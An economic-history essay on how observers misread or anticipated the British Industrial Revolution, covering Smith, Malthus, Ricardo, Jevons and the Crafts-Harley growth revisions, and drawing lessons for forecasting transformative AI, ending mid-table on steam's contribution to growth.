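# Missed and false signals in past industrial revolutions, and what they mean for forecasting transformative AI

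## Industrial revolutions, and what counts as a missed or false signal

An industrial revolution is a lasting change in how an economy produces, driven by new technology and followed by faster growth in output per person. Economic historians usually count three. The first began in Britain around 1760, with steam power and machines for making textiles. The second began around 1870, with electricity, industrial chemistry and the internal combustion engine. The third began in the middle of the twentieth century, with the computer. Many people living through these changes misread the evidence they had, and others predicted revolutions that never came. Economists and forecasters now study these episodes because they face the same problem with artificial intelligence (AI). They must judge from incomplete and partly wrong figures whether a transformation has begun.

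### Dating the three revolutions

In *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012), the Northwestern economist Robert Gordon gives a compact version of the usual dates. The first revolution (steam, railways) runs from 1750 to 1830, the second (electricity, the combustion engine, running water, chemicals, petroleum) from 1870 to 1900, and the third (computers, the web, mobile phones) from 1960 onwards. The dates for the first two cover the main inventions, whose economic effects continued long afterwards. Gordon credits the inventions of 1870–1900 with most of the fast productivity growth between 1890 and 1972.

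Robert Ayres counts five "technological transformations" rather than three industrial revolutions, a scheme that *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) takes up. He splits the British revolution into a shift from water power to coal (1770–1800) and the spread of steam to textiles and railways (1825–1850), and he adds a wave of synthetic materials and electronics (1930–1950). Either count leaves very few cases to draw lessons from.

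The sharpest dispute is over when growth began in Britain. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, put the start of English productivity growth at 1600. Lacking good output figures for the Middle Ages, they work backwards from two better-documented series, real wages and population. Their simplest model has output Y depending on productivity A, a fixed stock of land Z and labour L:

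Y = A · Z^α · L^(1−α)

If employers pay workers what an extra worker adds to output, then in logarithms the real wage is

w = φ + a − αl

where a is productivity, l is labour, φ is a constant and α measures how steeply wages fall as more people work the same land. Given wages, population and α, the equation yields productivity. Between 1300 and 1450 plague halved the English population and wages rose. The population then recovered and wages fell, until by 1630 both stood almost exactly where they had stood in 1300. Had productivity grown in the meantime, wages in 1630 would have been higher. During the seventeenth century they did begin to run above the level that the old relation predicted.

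From this the three economists estimate that productivity did not grow before 1600, then grew about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. They concede that assuming workers were paid exactly what they added is a strong assumption for pre-industrial England. The historian Gregory Clark built the main rival series from wages, rents and other payments to the factors of production. He found that English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, whereas the three economists estimate that it was 96% higher in 1850 than in 1500.

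Occupational records also point to the seventeenth century. A team led by the historian Leigh Shaw-Taylor compiled more than 160 million of them. The University of Cambridge's *‘Nation of makers’* (2024) reports that the share of British men working in agriculture fell from 64% in 1600 to 42% in 1740. The share making goods rose from 28% to 42% between 1600 and 1700, mostly in workshops and cottages without powered machinery. The share in manufacturing had long been flat by the early 1800s, when the mills were multiplying.

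This evidence doesn't move the Industrial Revolution back to 1600. Growth of 2% a decade adds up to about 10% over a fifty-year working life, which hardly anyone would notice. But the evidence does separate three dates that the textbook account treats as one: the slow beginnings of growth (around 1600, if Bouscasse and colleagues are right), the new machines (from about 1760) and the clear acceleration (after 1800).

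### The measures and the terms

Output per person is what an economy produces in a year divided by its population. Gordon (2018), in *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation*, cites an estimate by Stephen Broadberry and co-authors that output per person in Britain grew by only 0.2% a year from 1270 to 1700. Even at that rate, output per person more than doubles in 430 years.

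Output per person can rise without any technical improvement. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that this happened after the Black Death, when fewer people shared the same fields. Economists therefore also track total factor productivity, which is output relative to the combined inputs of labour, capital and land. If output grows by 3% in a year and the combined inputs by 2%, total factor productivity has grown by about 1%. Because this figure is the growth that measured inputs don't account for, it includes any errors in measuring them. It also depends on how much weight the economist gives each input.

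Those weights usually come from factor shares, the fractions of national income paid to labour, capital and land. In England after 1760, for example, land's share shrank. Steam power ran on coal, so producing energy no longer took up much land, and rents rose only modestly while labour and capital grew enormously.

A general purpose technology is used across most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions. The term comes from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, who gave the steam engine and the electric motor as likely past cases and semiconductors and computers as likely present ones. They call the third trait "innovational complementarities", meaning that research in the industries using the technology becomes more productive as the technology improves. The economics writer Niall Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial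 Revolution?*, contrasts steam power with a better bread oven, which makes only bakers more productive.

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* adds that the change must happen in a vastly shorter time. Its example is a world in which machines do the work and improve themselves, so that a shortage of workers no longer limits output.

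Definitions of "transformative AI" vary. Holden Karnofsky's 2016 definition requires a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call AI "transformative" if it has at least the effect of a single general purpose technology such as electricity, and reserve "radically transformative" for change on Karnofsky's scale. Two forecasters who expect the same developments could therefore give dates decades apart for "transformative AI" because they define it differently.

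### Missed, false and delayed signals

A signal here is any evidence about whether a transformation is coming or under way, such as a wage series, a share price, a count of machines or a working prototype. Economists who try to predict currency crises already have a framework for sorting signals. In *Leading indicators of currency crises*, Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart watch several indicators that tend to behave unusually before a crisis. They treat an indicator crossing a set threshold as a warning that a crisis may follow within 24 months. Lower thresholds miss fewer crises but produce more false alarms, so they choose a value that balances the two errors.

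In *Early Warning Systems for Currency Crises with Real-Time Data*, Boonman, Jacobs and colleagues (2017) sort the possible results into a two-by-two grid of signals against outcomes. The grid below adapts theirs to industrial revolutions.

| | A transformation came | No transformation came |
|---|---|---|
| **Signal present at the time** | True signal if observers took it seriously; missed signal if they overlooked it or explained it away | False signal |
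| **Signal absent at the time** | Delayed signal if the measure responded years or decades later; otherwise no warning at all | True silence |

The adaptation changes what "missed" means. In the currency models, a "missed crisis" is one that the model did not flag. In the history of technology, a missed signal is available evidence that people overlooked. If the measure itself had not yet moved, the signal is better called delayed. British productivity is the standard example. Kishtainy recounts the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that steam brought its gains only after 1830, partly because the industries using it were at first a small fraction of the economy. Even perfect productivity statistics would have shown an observer in 1800 little effect from steam.

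A false signal is evidence that people at the time took as a sign of a coming transformation when none was coming. The term also covers evidence wrongly taken to show that growth is ending, as when economists treat a slow decade as proof that it is over. In those cases, the event in the grid's columns is the end of growth, and the rest of the grid stays the same.

Technology has no agreed counterpart to the 24-month window. Without one, a prediction that a machine will "eventually" transform the economy can never be shown wrong, and a sceptic can always call a delayed signal absent by choosing a short enough window. Economists can fit a threshold statistically to larger samples of currency crises, but three revolutions are too few for that. Sorting the historical cases takes judgement, and some of them could go in more than one cell.

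### How a retrospective analysis works

The analyst first chooses a date and a set of observers, such as British political economists in 1800, and lists the evidence they had: figures as first published, prices, machines at work, and each other's arguments. The analyst then records what the observers expected and why, and only afterwards uses later data to determine whether a transformation followed. Finally, the analyst asks whether the observers could have interpreted the same evidence differently. The best proof of this is a contemporary who interpreted it differently.

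A historian compiling an inventory of missed and false signals can easily make the mistake of judging observers on data they did not have. Observers had real-time data, the figures available at the time, before later revision. Boonman and colleagues show how much real-time and revised data can differ, using the 2012 value of an example indicator. The forecast was 4.5 in 2011 and 0.2 in 2012. The first official figure, published in 2013, was −2.3, which was revised to −7.2 in 2014 and −6.9 in 2015. A historian who judges the 2011 forecasters by the 2015 figure is using a number with the opposite sign from the one they had.

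To test whether this matters for prediction, they then fitted two kinds of warning model to eight Latin American and Central and Eastern European countries over 1990–2009 and used them to predict currency crises in 2010–2014, once with the latest revised data and once with early estimates. Both kinds did worse on the early estimates. Currency crises are very different from industrial revolutions, but early estimates can mislead forecasters about both, and statisticians later revised the US productivity figures of the 1990s too.

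The gap is wider still for the eighteenth century, because most of the series did not exist then. Broadberry and his co-authors published their estimates of British output back to 1270 in 2015. Nobody in 1700 had figures for the seventeenth-century shift out of farming, which Shaw-Taylor's team had to assemble from wills, parish registers and probate inventories. Agriculture's share of the workforce fell by a third in 140 years and no one raised the alarm, which resembles a missed signal, but contemporaries could at most have noticed the weavers and nail-makers in their own county.

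Hindsight also affects which evidence an analyst looks for. One standing criticism of crisis models, which Boonman and colleagues list, is that researchers choose the indicators after they know which crises occurred. A historian who knows that steam power prevailed will look for early counts of steam engines, but a reader in 1780 had no particular reason to watch engines rather than canals or the harvest. The idea of a single "Industrial Revolution" also developed late. The phrase dates from the early nineteenth century, but according to the article *Arnold Toynbee and the Industrial Revolution*, the first and most influential attempt to treat the change as history was Toynbee's lectures, published in 1884.

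The other main trap is selection. Steam, electricity and computers are on everyone's list because they succeeded, and an analyst who studies only them fills in only the left-hand column of the grid. Even if all three showed rapid early improvement and drew excited investors, the analyst could not learn from them how often those signs lead nowhere, which is what a forecaster looking at a new technology needs to know. The usual lists can hide the problem. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone name nuclear power as a general purpose technology alongside electricity and the combustion engine, although its economic reach never came near theirs. The remedy is to include technologies that people expected to transform the economy but that did not, along with spurts of growth that died away.

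Warnings can change the outcomes they predict, and there is no clean way to correct for this. Boonman and colleagues note that a warning may lead governments to prevent the crisis, so that a correct signal is recorded as a false alarm, or it may frighten investors and bring on a crisis that would not otherwise have happened. Technology forecasts can have both kinds of effect. Excitement about a new machine attracts the money to build it, and alarm about its effects can lead to laws that limit them.

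### Why AI forecasters turn to this record

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the White House Council of Economic Advisers compares AI to the Industrial Revolution. The title comes from Kenneth Pomeranz's history of how Europe pulled ahead of China. In a passage quoted in Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026), the council wrote of AI's "parallels to the Industrial Revolution" and its potential to raise GDP significantly in countries that embrace it. Kishtainy draws a more cautious lesson from the same history. He thinks AI is probably a new general purpose technology, and he expects its effects to arrive faster than those of steam or electricity. But he still expects them to take time, because firms must first reorganise around it.

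Forecasters also want to know whether growth broke sharply from its earlier path during the Industrial Revolution, because if it did, it could do so again. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) lists several attempts to answer this question but does not offer a considered view of its own.

The most practical reason concerns the bottom row of the grid. Kishtainy describes AI's contribution to productivity so far as modest, and some commentators already speak of a new "productivity paradox". We would expect productivity figures to barely move if AI will never transform the economy, but also in the early years of a transformation whose effects take decades to reach the statistics. Forecasters cannot tell these cases apart from the figures alone. Past cases give them some idea of how long each measure took to change, and which other evidence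 changed first.

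## Economists who expected growth to stop, 1776–1865

Britain's leading economists expected growth to stop, even though they were writing during the Industrial Revolution. Adam Smith published *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* in 1776, Thomas Malthus published *An Essay on the Principle of Population* in 1798, and David Ricardo published *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1817. Historians call these three and their followers the classical economists. All three knew that England had grown richer over the previous two centuries, but they ruled out prolonged growth because of an argument about land that fitted the record of every earlier economy.

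### From fixed land to a stationary state

The argument begins with three inputs to production: land, labour and capital (which Smith called "stock"). Population can grow and savings can add to capital, but a country can't add much to its land. E. A. Wrigley, a Cambridge historian of population and energy, points out in a VoxEU essay that land supplied wool, leather and timber as well as food, and that smelting metal took great quantities of wood or charcoal. To produce more of almost anything, people had to plough worse soil or work the good soil harder.

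Both courses run into diminishing returns, meaning that each additional worker adds less to the harvest than the one before. Ricardo illustrated this with numbered grades of land. Farmers need a price of £3 a quarter (eight bushels) to grow corn profitably on land No. 4, £3 10s. on No. 5 and £4 on No. 6. He used these numbers to show the effect of falling corn prices, but they also show the effect of rising ones. If a growing population needs the corn from No. 6, the price of all corn has to rise to £4. A farmer on No. 4 then receives £1 a quarter more than he needs to stay in business, and his landlord takes the £1 as rent.

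Expensive corn also cuts into profits, because employers must pay higher money wages just so that labourers can keep eating as they did before. Ricardo thought this pressure on profits was permanent, imposed "by the laws of nature, which have limited the productive powers of the land". He thought better machines and farming methods could relieve it from time to time, but that it would always return. Once profits are too low to reward saving, capital stops growing. Demand for labour then stops growing too, followed by population and output, and the economy reaches what is called the stationary state.

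Malthus argued that wages could not stay high even while growth continued. An unchecked population, he wrote, doubles every 25 years, while food production can at best rise by a fixed amount in the same time. After a century there would be sixteen times as many people but only five times as much food. Hunger, disease and late marriage therefore keep the population down, and any rise in wages brings more children until wages fall again. Smith had already described the same mechanism, writing that the demand for men "necessarily regulates the production of men".

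In his chapter *Of the Profits of Stock*, Smith argued that a country that had acquired its "full complement of riches", given its soil, climate and position, could advance no further, and that both wages and profits there would probably be very low. He thought labourers were best off while a country was still advancing, and called the stationary state "dull" and the declining one "melancholy". His example of a country that had long stood still was China, because travellers of his own time described its farms and crowds almost as Marco Polo had five centuries earlier. Holland, where the government could borrow at 2%, seemed to him close to its limit.

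Smith had no figures for profits, so he used interest rates as a stand-in. The legal maximum rate in England had fallen from 10% under Henry VIII to 5% under Queen Anne. Smith explained that profits fall because a prosperous country has more capital competing for the same business, though merchants tended to take falling profits as a sign that trade was decaying. But on his theory profits fall throughout a country's advance and are lowest when growth ends, so he could not tell from the interest rate how near that point was.

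### Wrigley's explanation: coal removed the premise

In *The classical economists* (2016), a chapter of his book *The Path to Sustained Growth*, Wrigley argues that the classical economists reasoned correctly but about the wrong kind of economy. He calls the economy they described "organic", because it drew nearly all its energy and materials from plants and animals. Plants capture less than 0.5% of the solar energy that falls on them. People and draught animals turned some of that into muscle power, and wood supplied the heat. An organic economy can grow by trading and specialising, as England's had, but each year's plant growth limits it. Wrigley finds that the three economists explicitly rejected the possibility of exponential growth, which he defines as output doubling at least every 50 years (about 1.4% a year or more).

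Coal is plant growth stored over geological time, so burning it takes up almost no land. Wrigley calculates that making iron with charcoal on the scale of the mid-nineteenth century would have required woodland covering the whole of Britain. Industries switched to coal in stages. Coal could easily heat a salt pan or a dye vat, where a metal wall kept the smoke away from the product. Ironmaking took decades longer to switch, because impurities passed from the coal into the metal. Even then coal supplied only heat, and most movement still came from muscle. The steam engine turned heat into motion, which removed the energy limit for factories, mines and transport.

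This explains the energy and materials better than the food, and the worst squeeze in Ricardo's theory comes from corn. Britain escaped it partly by using other countries' land, paying for imported grain with manufactures made in coal-fired factories. Ricardo's gloomiest results describe a country that feeds itself, and he himself wanted Parliament to open the ports to foreign corn, with a duty that shrank each year so that farmers could withdraw their capital from poor soils. Parliament did not repeal the Corn Laws, which restricted imports, until 1846.

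A few writers questioned the premise at the time. Piercy Ravenstone argued in 1821 that knowledge is power in raising food, as in everything else, and that "it converts the barren soil into a garden". Thomas Hodgskin quoted him with approval in *Popular Political Economy* (1827) but thought he had merely stated the point. Neither man had figures to show that knowledge could outpace diminishing returns for generations, and no country had yet shown it in the 1820s.

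### What other contemporaries noticed

Most non-economists also missed the larger change, according to the fullest survey of their writing. In *Reconstructing the Industrial Revolution*, Riello and O'Brien (2004) compare British commentary with about 70 travel diaries and reports by foreign visitors, most written between 1815 and 1851. They conclude that very few educated Britons in the decades after the Napoleonic Wars thought they were living through a revolution that mattered beyond Britain. The classical economists wrote little about machinery and industry in their books, which were mainly about how income is divided and how markets work.

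There were exceptions, and some were early:

- In 1799 the French observer Otto was already using the term "industrial revolution". The chemist and former minister Chaptal used it in 1819 and the economist Blanqui in 1837.
- In 1814 Patrick Colquhoun, who compiled estimates of the British Empire's wealth, wrote with some sense that society was breaking with its past. The mill owner Robert Owen did so shortly afterwards.
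- Friedrich Engels used the term in 1844, before it was common in English.

Riello and O'Brien also describe a less famous group of writers, including Charles Babbage, Andrew Ure and George Porter, who measured and celebrated Britain's industrial progress. A few political economists outside the classical school even thought machinery, steam and Lancashire's cotton mills might solve Malthus's problem.

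Foreign visitors to Britain saw the machines but wrote mostly about squalor, child labour and the gap between rich and poor. The Swiss manufacturer Escher, touring in 1814, compared the factory chimneys to Egyptian obelisks, and Alexis de Tocqueville counted thirty or forty factories on the hills as he approached Manchester. Many visitors thought British prosperity rested on false foundations. The Italian traveller Beltrami called farming permanent and compared commercial industry to the moon, which wanes. Hardly anyone from western Europe expected catching up with Britain to be difficult. The French economist Michel Chevalier complained that his fellow visitors marvelled at the ships and the gaslight and never asked what had produced so much wealth.

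Geography explains much of this. Industry was concentrated in a few districts, while most of the ruling class lived in the countryside or in London and Bath. Politicians had followed overseas trade figures since 1688 but had no comparable figures for production. Riello and O'Brien also acknowledge that their sample of travellers is not representative, and we can't infer from a diary's complaints about smoke what its writer expected incomes to be fifty years later.

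The observers in the survey noticed change much more often than they expected growth to last. Most of them recorded the mills and engines in detail but explained them as a local evil or a passing advantage. By the definitions used here, these observers missed the signal.

### How much had happened by 1776, 1798 and 1817

The economic historian William Kennedy (2001), in *Hands hidden, change unseen*, accepts Wrigley's view that neither Smith nor any of his contemporaries was meaningfully aware of the Industrial Revolution. Whether this counts against them depends on what they could have seen, and Wrigley's estimates of energy use in England and Wales are one way to check. The percentages below are coal's share of total energy use, calculated from his figures.

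| Decade | Total energy used per year (terajoules) | Share from coal |
|---|---|---|
| 1561–70 | 65,130 | 11% |
| 1700–09 | 168,940 | 50% |
| 1750–59 | 230,850 | 61% |
| 1800–09 | 517,080 | 79% |
| 1850–59 | 1,835,300 | 92% |

By the time Smith wrote, coal already supplied well over half the country's energy. People did not know the percentage, but they could see the trade. Around 1700, the ships carrying coal down the east coast made up roughly half the tonnage of the merchant navy. But much of this coal was burned in household fires, and that use gave no sign that coal would soon drive spinning machines. James Watt and Matthew Boulton set their first commercial steam engines to work in 1776, the year Smith's book appeared.

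Smith did not think growth was about to end. He wrote that England's wealth had been growing "faster and faster" since the time of Henry VIII. He believed there was a limit to how rich a country could become, but that "perhaps no country has ever yet arrived at this degree of opulence". He thought even China might become richer under better laws, and that new territory or new branches of trade could raise profits again in an advancing country. He also expected employers with more capital to divide up the work more finely and find better machines. Because he did not say when growth would reach its limit, there is a stronger case that he underestimated how far it could go than that he missed the Industrial Revolution.

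Great Britain's population nearly doubled in fifty years, from 10.5 million in the 1801 census to 20.8 million in the 1851 census. Smith had reported the common belief that it would take at least 500 years to double. Gregory King, a leading statistician of the 1690s, had estimated that England's next doubling would take about 600 years.

Malthus had no census. Riello and O'Brien note that before 1801 a sizeable minority of educated people believed the population was stagnant or even shrinking. Malthus took his 25-year doubling time for population from North America, where land was plentiful. His theory described English history rather well up to the seventeenth century. Bouscasse and colleagues found that wages then began to depart from the old pattern. Malthus could not have seen this change, because historians assembled the data series that reveal it long after his death.

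Ricardo is more open to the charge. By 1817 coal supplied about four-fifths of energy, Lancashire's cotton industry was astonishing visitors, and the censuses of 1801 and 1811 had shown the population rising fast. But he, too, wrote at a confusing time. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity growth had only just risen from 2% to 5% a decade, and Britain had just come out of more than twenty years of war and into a slump. Ricardo warned that people often mistake the distress caused by such a change for real national decline, and that it would "perhaps be difficult to point out any marks" that separate the two. He correctly judged that capital was moving from one trade to another and that the nation would advance again. He was less accurate about who would gain from the advance, since land's share of national income later fell.

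### Ricardo changes his mind about machines

Machinery was the one part of the transformation that no economist could overlook. Andrea Maneschi, a historian of economic thought, describes it as a visible sign of sweeping change that much of the working class saw as a threat. The Luddites broke machines, and other workers rioted after losing their jobs to machines. Ricardo had long held that machines benefit everyone after a short adjustment. In 1821, he added a chapter called "On Machinery" to the third edition of his *Principles* and withdrew that opinion with respect to workers.

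His argument rests on a worked example. A capitalist who farms and makes necessities has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 for wages. Each year his workers produce goods worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves a profit of £2,000, or 10% on his £20,000. One year he puts half his men to building a machine. At the end of the year he owns a machine worth £7,500, but the other half have made only £7,500 worth of food and necessities. After he takes his usual £2,000 profit, £5,500 is left for wages.

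| | Before the machine | After the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, tools and machine | £7,000 | £14,500 |
| Fund for paying wages | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Goods produced each year | £15,000 | £7,500 |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 |

The capitalist is no worse off, and his £2,000 buys more if the machine makes goods cheaper, but the fund for employing workers has fallen by more than half. Ricardo concluded that what he called the net produce, from which landlords and capitalists live, can hold steady or grow while the gross produce, which supports the labourers, shrinks. He therefore held that the workers' opinion that machines often harmed them was "not founded on prejudice and error" and was supported by economic principles.

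The result holds only if the men who build the machine leave food production to do so and the machine arrives suddenly. Ricardo admitted that inventions arrive gradually and that employers mostly pay for them from new savings, not existing wages. Cheaper goods would also let capitalists save more, and he expected those savings in time to restore the demand for labour. He opposed any attempt to discourage machines, because capital would go abroad. Other economists still took Ricardo's narrow case seriously. Nassau Senior, in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), listed it as one of only two ways in which machinery could lower the general level of wages. The other was a machine that uses up more of the goods workers live on than it produces, as a farm horse may when it eats oats grown on land that once fed men.

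Ricardo's chapter on machinery identified a real risk to workers. In the following decades British real wages stagnated while output per worker rose, a period now called Engels' pause, and twentieth-century economists returned to the question of whether machines harm workers when they worried about automation. But Ricardo did not consider whether machinery changed his view that growth must stop. He attributed mechanisation to scarce land. As population grows, food becomes harder to produce, wages rise to cover its price, and the higher wages lead employers to use machines instead. America, where food was cheap, had less reason to use them. Ricardo correctly forecast that a growing share of capital would go into machinery, but he still expected food to become more expensive as the economy grew.

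### Jevons moves the limit from land to coal

By mid-century the land argument had lost some of its force, although John Stuart Mill still devoted a chapter to the stationary state in 1848 and thought life in it might be pleasant. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons applied the argument to coal. *The Coal Question* accepts that Britain had escaped the limits of its farmland. The repeal of the Corn Laws, Jevons wrote, "throws us from corn upon coal". Because coal lay in fixed seams and miners took the cheapest first, he expected diminishing returns in mining too.

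Official coal statistics went back only to 1854. From these and older local records he judged that coal use was growing at about 3.5% a year, and he projected that rate forward from the 83.6 million tons raised in 1861:

coal use after t years = 83.6 × 1.035^t million tons

At that rate, coal use would double every twenty years and multiply 31 times in a century, reaching about 2,607 million tons in 1961. Total use from 1861 to 1970 would be more than 100,000 million tons. The geologist Edward Hull had estimated that Britain had about 83,500 million tons of coal within 4,000 feet of the surface.

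Jevons calculated that Britain would burn 2,607 million tons of coal in 1961 if consumption kept growing at the same rate. He used the figure to show that such growth was impossible, and concluded that "we cannot long maintain our present rate of increase of consumption". He expected deeper pits to make coal expensive long before it ran out. British manufacturers would then lose their advantage over countries with cheaper coal, and the nation's progress would slow and stop. Later events can test only the last step, that more expensive coal would end Britain's progress.

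| Year | Jevons's 3.5% path (million tons) | Coal actually raised in the UK (million tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1871 | 118 | 117 |
| 1881 | 166 | 154 |
| 1901 | 331 | 219 |
| 1911 | 467 | 272 |
| 1961 | 2,607 | about 190 |

Jevons's projection of British coal output was almost exact for ten years. Coal output then fell further and further behind the projection, peaked at 287 million tons in 1913 and declined, which shows how little a forecast's accuracy in its first decade proves. Jevons was right that the growth of coal use could not last. But British economic output per person more than doubled between 1865 and 1961, even though coal output in 1961 was only about a fourteenth of what his growth rate implied.

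Oil explains very little of the gap between Jevons's projection and Britain's actual coal use, although his failure to foresee it is the usual explanation. In 1961 oil supplied about a quarter of Britain's energy, and all the country's fuels together were equivalent to less than 300 million tons of coal, about a ninth of the projection. Jevons did miss a signal when he dismissed oil, but it was a faint one in 1865. Drillers had been producing petroleum in Pennsylvania only since 1859, and he called it "the Essence of Coal" and thought its supply smaller and less certain than coal's.

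The failed assumption was that a growing economy must keep burning fuel at anything like the old rate. Total energy use grew by a little over 1% a year during that century. Engines and power stations got far more work from each ton of fuel, and the economy moved towards goods and services that needed less fuel. The classical economists had assumed that growth depended on the area of farmland, and Jevons that it depended on tons of coal, but growth came to depend less on both.

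Jevons knew that engines were becoming more efficient, but he argued that, contrary to common belief, this would increase coal use. If an engine needs less coal for the same work, the work becomes cheaper and people want more of it. Total coal use rises whenever demand for the work grows by a larger factor than the coal needed per unit of work falls. His best example was the Scottish iron industry, where ironmasters cut the coal needed for a ton of iron to less than a third between 1830 and 1863, while their total coal use rose tenfold. Iron output must therefore have grown more than thirtyfold.

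Economists now call this the Jevons paradox. The Scottish figures don't show how much of the increase came from efficiency, because the railways would have needed more iron anyway. The effect also depends on how strongly demand responds to a lower price. That response was strong for iron and steam power in the 1840s, when whole industries had yet to adopt them, and weaker in Britain a century later, when efficiency rose and coal output fell. Jevons identified a real effect, but he assumed that the added demand would always outweigh the coal saved through efficiency.

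He was also right that Britain's position in the world would weaken. The United States had far larger coalfields that were cheaper to work, and he expected industry to grow around them at Britain's expense. American coal output passed Britain's in 1899.

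## Why British growth figures barely moved, 1760–1830

Even perfect figures for national output would have given Smith, Malthus and Ricardo little sign of the Industrial Revolution. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) compares the best modern estimates of output per worker with real earnings (wages adjusted for the cost of living). Both series are set to 100 in 1770.

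| Year | Output per worker | Real earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100 | 100 |
| 1780 | 104 | 105 |
| 1790 | 104 | 109 |
| 1800 | 114 | 109 |
| 1810 | 119 | 110 |
| 1820 | 116 | 112 |
| 1830 | 125 | 114 |
| 1840 | 144 | 127 |
| 1850 | 154 | 149 |
| 1860 | 164 | 155 |

Someone with these figures in 1820 would have seen that output per worker had risen 16% in fifty years, or about 0.3% a year, and had fallen slightly over the last ten years, the decade in which Ricardo published his *Principles*. Growth clearly accelerated only after 1830, when it reached 0.9% a year.

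### How Crafts and Harley lowered the estimates

In the early 1980s Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley rebuilt the estimates of British growth and found that it was much slower than economic historians had thought. Later work by Stephen Broadberry and his co-authors broadly confirmed their findings. The earlier standard source, *British Economic Growth, 1688–1959* (1962) by Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, estimated that output per worker grew by 1.3% a year between 1800 and 1830. Historians who relied on it thought that good statistics would have shown an obvious break.

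| Measure | Years | Older estimate (% a year) | Revised estimate (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial output | Late 18th century | Over 3 | About 2 |
| Output per worker | 1800–30 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Total factor productivity | Before 1800 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Total factor productivity | 1800–30 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Total factor productivity | Mid-19th century | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Charles Feinstein's 1981 estimates show British productivity growth surging after 1800 and then slowing. If they were right, an economist with good statistics in 1815 could hardly have missed the surge. Crafts's revised estimates, which cover 1770–1800, 1800–30 and 1830–60, show productivity growth rising slowly without a surge. The industrial figures come from *The Industrial Revolution as the Escape from the Malthusian Trap* (Komlos 2003).

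The main change was in the weights statisticians gave to cotton and iron. These industries grew fastest but were still small in the eighteenth century, and the older indices gave them too much weight. An index of industrial output adds up the growth of each industry in proportion to its size. If cotton makes up 5% of industrial output and grows by 7% a year, while all other industries grow by 1%, industry as a whole grows by 1.3% a year (0.05 × 7 + 0.95 × 1). A statistician who gives cotton a weight of 20% gets 2.2% from the same production records. Deane and Cole had also used an unsuitable price index to convert money incomes into real output.

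Wrigley points out in his lecture *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* that Crafts and Harley, who lowered the estimates of Britain's growth, hardly changed those of its output in the middle of the nineteenth century. If Britain reached the same level of output by growing more slowly, it must have been richer at the start, so some of its growth came before the famous machines. Crafts's 1985 estimates, which the lecture cites, put growth in output per head at 0.31% a year in 1700–60 and 0.35% in 1780–1801. Nobody could have noticed a difference of 0.04 percentage points among the harvest failures and wars of those years.

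Total output is more informative than output per head. Its growth nearly doubled between the same two periods, from 0.69% to 1.32% a year, but faster population growth offset almost all of the gain. Under the classical theory of diminishing returns to land, so many extra people should have reduced output per head. An observer who believed that theory and had perfect accounts would have had reason to wonder why this had not happened.

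Some historians concluded from the lower figures that "Industrial Revolution" is a misnomer. Goldstone (2009), in *From Sociology and Economics to World History*, describes late-eighteenth-century growth as almost as slow as that of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Mokyr, in *Editor's Introduction*, describes a growing but not universal consensus that early growth was slow. Komlos accepts the figures but rejects the conclusion, arguing that the change still looks revolutionary over centuries because productivity rose fast enough to more than offset both population growth and diminishing returns. His argument is sound, since average growth can be slow even when a small part of the economy is changing very fast.

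### A fast sector inside a slow economy

A simple formula shows how. Divide the economy into a modern sector and the rest, and let s be the modern sector's share of output:

aggregate growth = s × growth of the modern sector + (1 − s) × growth of the rest

Suppose, for illustration, that the modern sector starts with 10% of output and grows by 4% a year, while the rest grows by 0.5%. Aggregate growth in the first year is 0.10 × 4% + 0.90 × 0.5% = 0.85%. Because the modern sector grows faster, its share of output rises, and aggregate growth climbs towards 4%.

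| Years from the start | Modern sector's share of output | Aggregate growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.85 |
| 30 | 24% | 1.3 |
| 60 | 46% | 2.1 |

The aggregate growth rate more than doubles in sixty years, although each sector grows at a constant rate. A forecaster who extended the opening rate of 0.85% for sixty years would expect the economy to grow by two-thirds, but it would grow by about 127%. To do better, the forecaster would need separate figures for the modern sector. They would also need a reason to believe that it could keep growing at 4% until it was large, because many small industries grow fast for a decade and then stop.

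Komlos reports that Britain's modern sector still employed fewer than 20% of workers in 1841. Agriculture, domestic service and construction were three of the four largest employers at mid-century. Crafts counts more narrowly and finds that textiles, metals and machine-making together provided 13.4% of jobs in 1851.

Falling prices also slowed the shift. The share s is measured by the value of output, so it rises more slowly when the modern sector's prices fall. If those prices in the example fell by 2% a year relative to other prices, the sector's share after sixty years would be about 20% instead of 46%, and aggregate growth would be 1.2%. Something like this happened with cotton cloth. As machines made it cheaper, a given quantity added less to measured growth. Between 1801 and 1840, the price of British exports relative to imports fell by more than 40%.

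### Steam before 1830

Steam power started from an even smaller share. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) measures its effect using a method that economists had developed for computers. The method counts two contributions to output per worker, one from firms installing more of the technology per worker and the other from the technology becoming cheaper to run.

To estimate how much the increase in steam power per worker added to growth, Crafts multiplied the share of national income earned by steam engines by the growth of steam horsepower per worker. In 1800–30 the share was 0.4% and the growth rate 3.9% a year, which gives about 0.02 percentage points of growth a year. To estimate the contribution from cheaper steam power, he tracked what a horsepower cost a Lancashire textile mill. The cost was £20.40 a year in both 1800 and 1830, so he entered zero for those decades.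 He then did similar calculations for railways.

| Years | Stationary engines | Railways | Total (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
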